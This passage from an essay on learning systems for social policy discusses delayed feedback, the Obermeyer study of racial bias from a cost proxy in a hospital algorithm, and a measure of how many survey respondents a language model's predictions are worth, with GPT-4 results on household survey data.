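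Card and Smith also doubt that reinforcement learning will work for most social policy. It has succeeded where the environment is stable, the possible actions are few, the reward is clear and data are plentiful, and they expect most areas of policy to meet none of these conditions. Their description fits a housing reform that a country tries once, but it seems too pessimistic about cash transfers, which thousands of households can receive in much the same form.

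### When results arrive late

Delayed feedback limits how often a system can correct itself. An online platform that runs two-week tests one after another can learn from 26 a year. A ministry that waits ten years to judge each job programme before designing the next can learn from four in 40 years. By then the economy may have changed so much that the early results no longer apply.

The ministry could start a new programme every year instead of waiting, but it would have launched ten before it saw the first result. If a hidden late harm makes each one 100 units worse than doing nothing, those ten would reduce total welfare by 1,000 units before the system could learn from any of them. Surrogates can give an earlier signal, but only if the harm affects something researchers measure early.

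Learning from effects that take 10 or 20 years requires records that cover the whole period, and somebody has to start keeping them well before the system needs them. Records can't help with effects on people who will live in 2150, because no result can arrive in time to train any system that acts today.

### When the feedback measures something else

Sometimes a system gets plenty of quick feedback about everyone it serves, but the feedback measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such case, a commercial tool that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

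The assumption failed for Black patients, who had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. At the same predicted cost, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The tool predicted costs well for both groups, so more cost data would not have helped. Checking its accuracy would have revealed the problem only if someone had compared its scores with a direct measure of health. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of cost and health instead, the bias fell by 84%.

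A welfare maximiser could easily make the same mistake on a larger scale. If it measured how much people value a clinic by what they pay to reach it, it would underestimate the benefit to people with little money. It would therefore need to know how the proxy relates to welfare for different groups. Asking a few thousand people in each group about their lives may be enough, since researchers can use the answers to correct the proxy for everyone else. But the sample has to include the groups for whom the proxy fails, and researchers may not know in advance which groups those are.

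### How much data a language model's knowledge replaces

Language models have learned from an enormous record of how people live, which might make up for some of the missing feedback. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of it they make up for. A language model predicts something about a set of people, and then an ordinary statistical method is trained on data from more and more people until it predicts as well as the model. The number of people needed is the model's equivalent sample size.

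Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a long-running survey of American households. They gave the model a description of each person, including age, job, education, family and health, and had it predict four facts about that person. The survey data came out in October 2024, after the model's stated knowledge cutoff of April 2023, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

| Prediction | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size (at least) |
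|---|---|---|
| Whether the person owns a home | Wrong 24% of the time | 590 to 676 people |
| Whether the person drinks | Wrong 40% of the time | 41 to 59 people |
| Hourly wage | Typically about $12.50 | 17 to 20 people |
| Whether the person smokes | Wrong 23% of the time | 1 person |

The sample sizes are lower limits at 95% confidence, and the ranges come from using two statistical methods for comparison. GPT-4's knowledge of home ownership was as informative as a decent-sized survey, but its knowledge of smoking was no more informative than data from one person. Its error rate didn't reveal this difference, because it was wrong about equally often on both topics. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may match larger samples.

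These figures concern facts about people, but a system that chooses between actions needs to know treatment effects, the changes each action would cause. Gao and colleagues explain how to extend the measure to these. A researcher would ask the model directly how much, say, free health insurance would change a particular person's visits to the doctor, then compare its answers with those of a statistical method trained on a randomised experiment. Gao and colleagues have not yet run this test. The figures for outcomes cannot replace it, because Li and Ji found that a model can predict people's answers well and still get the effects wrong.

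If a model could predict the job programme's average effect as precisely as an experiment on 600 people could measure it, the standard error would be about 0.08 SD. That would be very useful for forecasting the effect on participants, who gain about 0.5 SD, and the ministry might be able to skip a pilot. For bystanders, the same error would be about 160 times the break-even loss.

Equivalent sample size can also make a model look more useful than it is. Suppose a model has learned only that programmes like this one typically change bystanders' welfare by about 0.001 SD, in either direction. If it always predicts zero, it will be as accurate as an experiment with two million people in each group. But its prediction gives no information about whether this programme helps or harms bystanders, which is what the ministry needs to find out.

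Knowledge of how a programme works could be more useful here than any survey. Before the ministry has collected any data, a language model trained on reports of the French experiment could predict that job counselling may take jobs from other people when employers have few vacancies. The ministry would still have to ask employers in its own district to learn whether this is true there.
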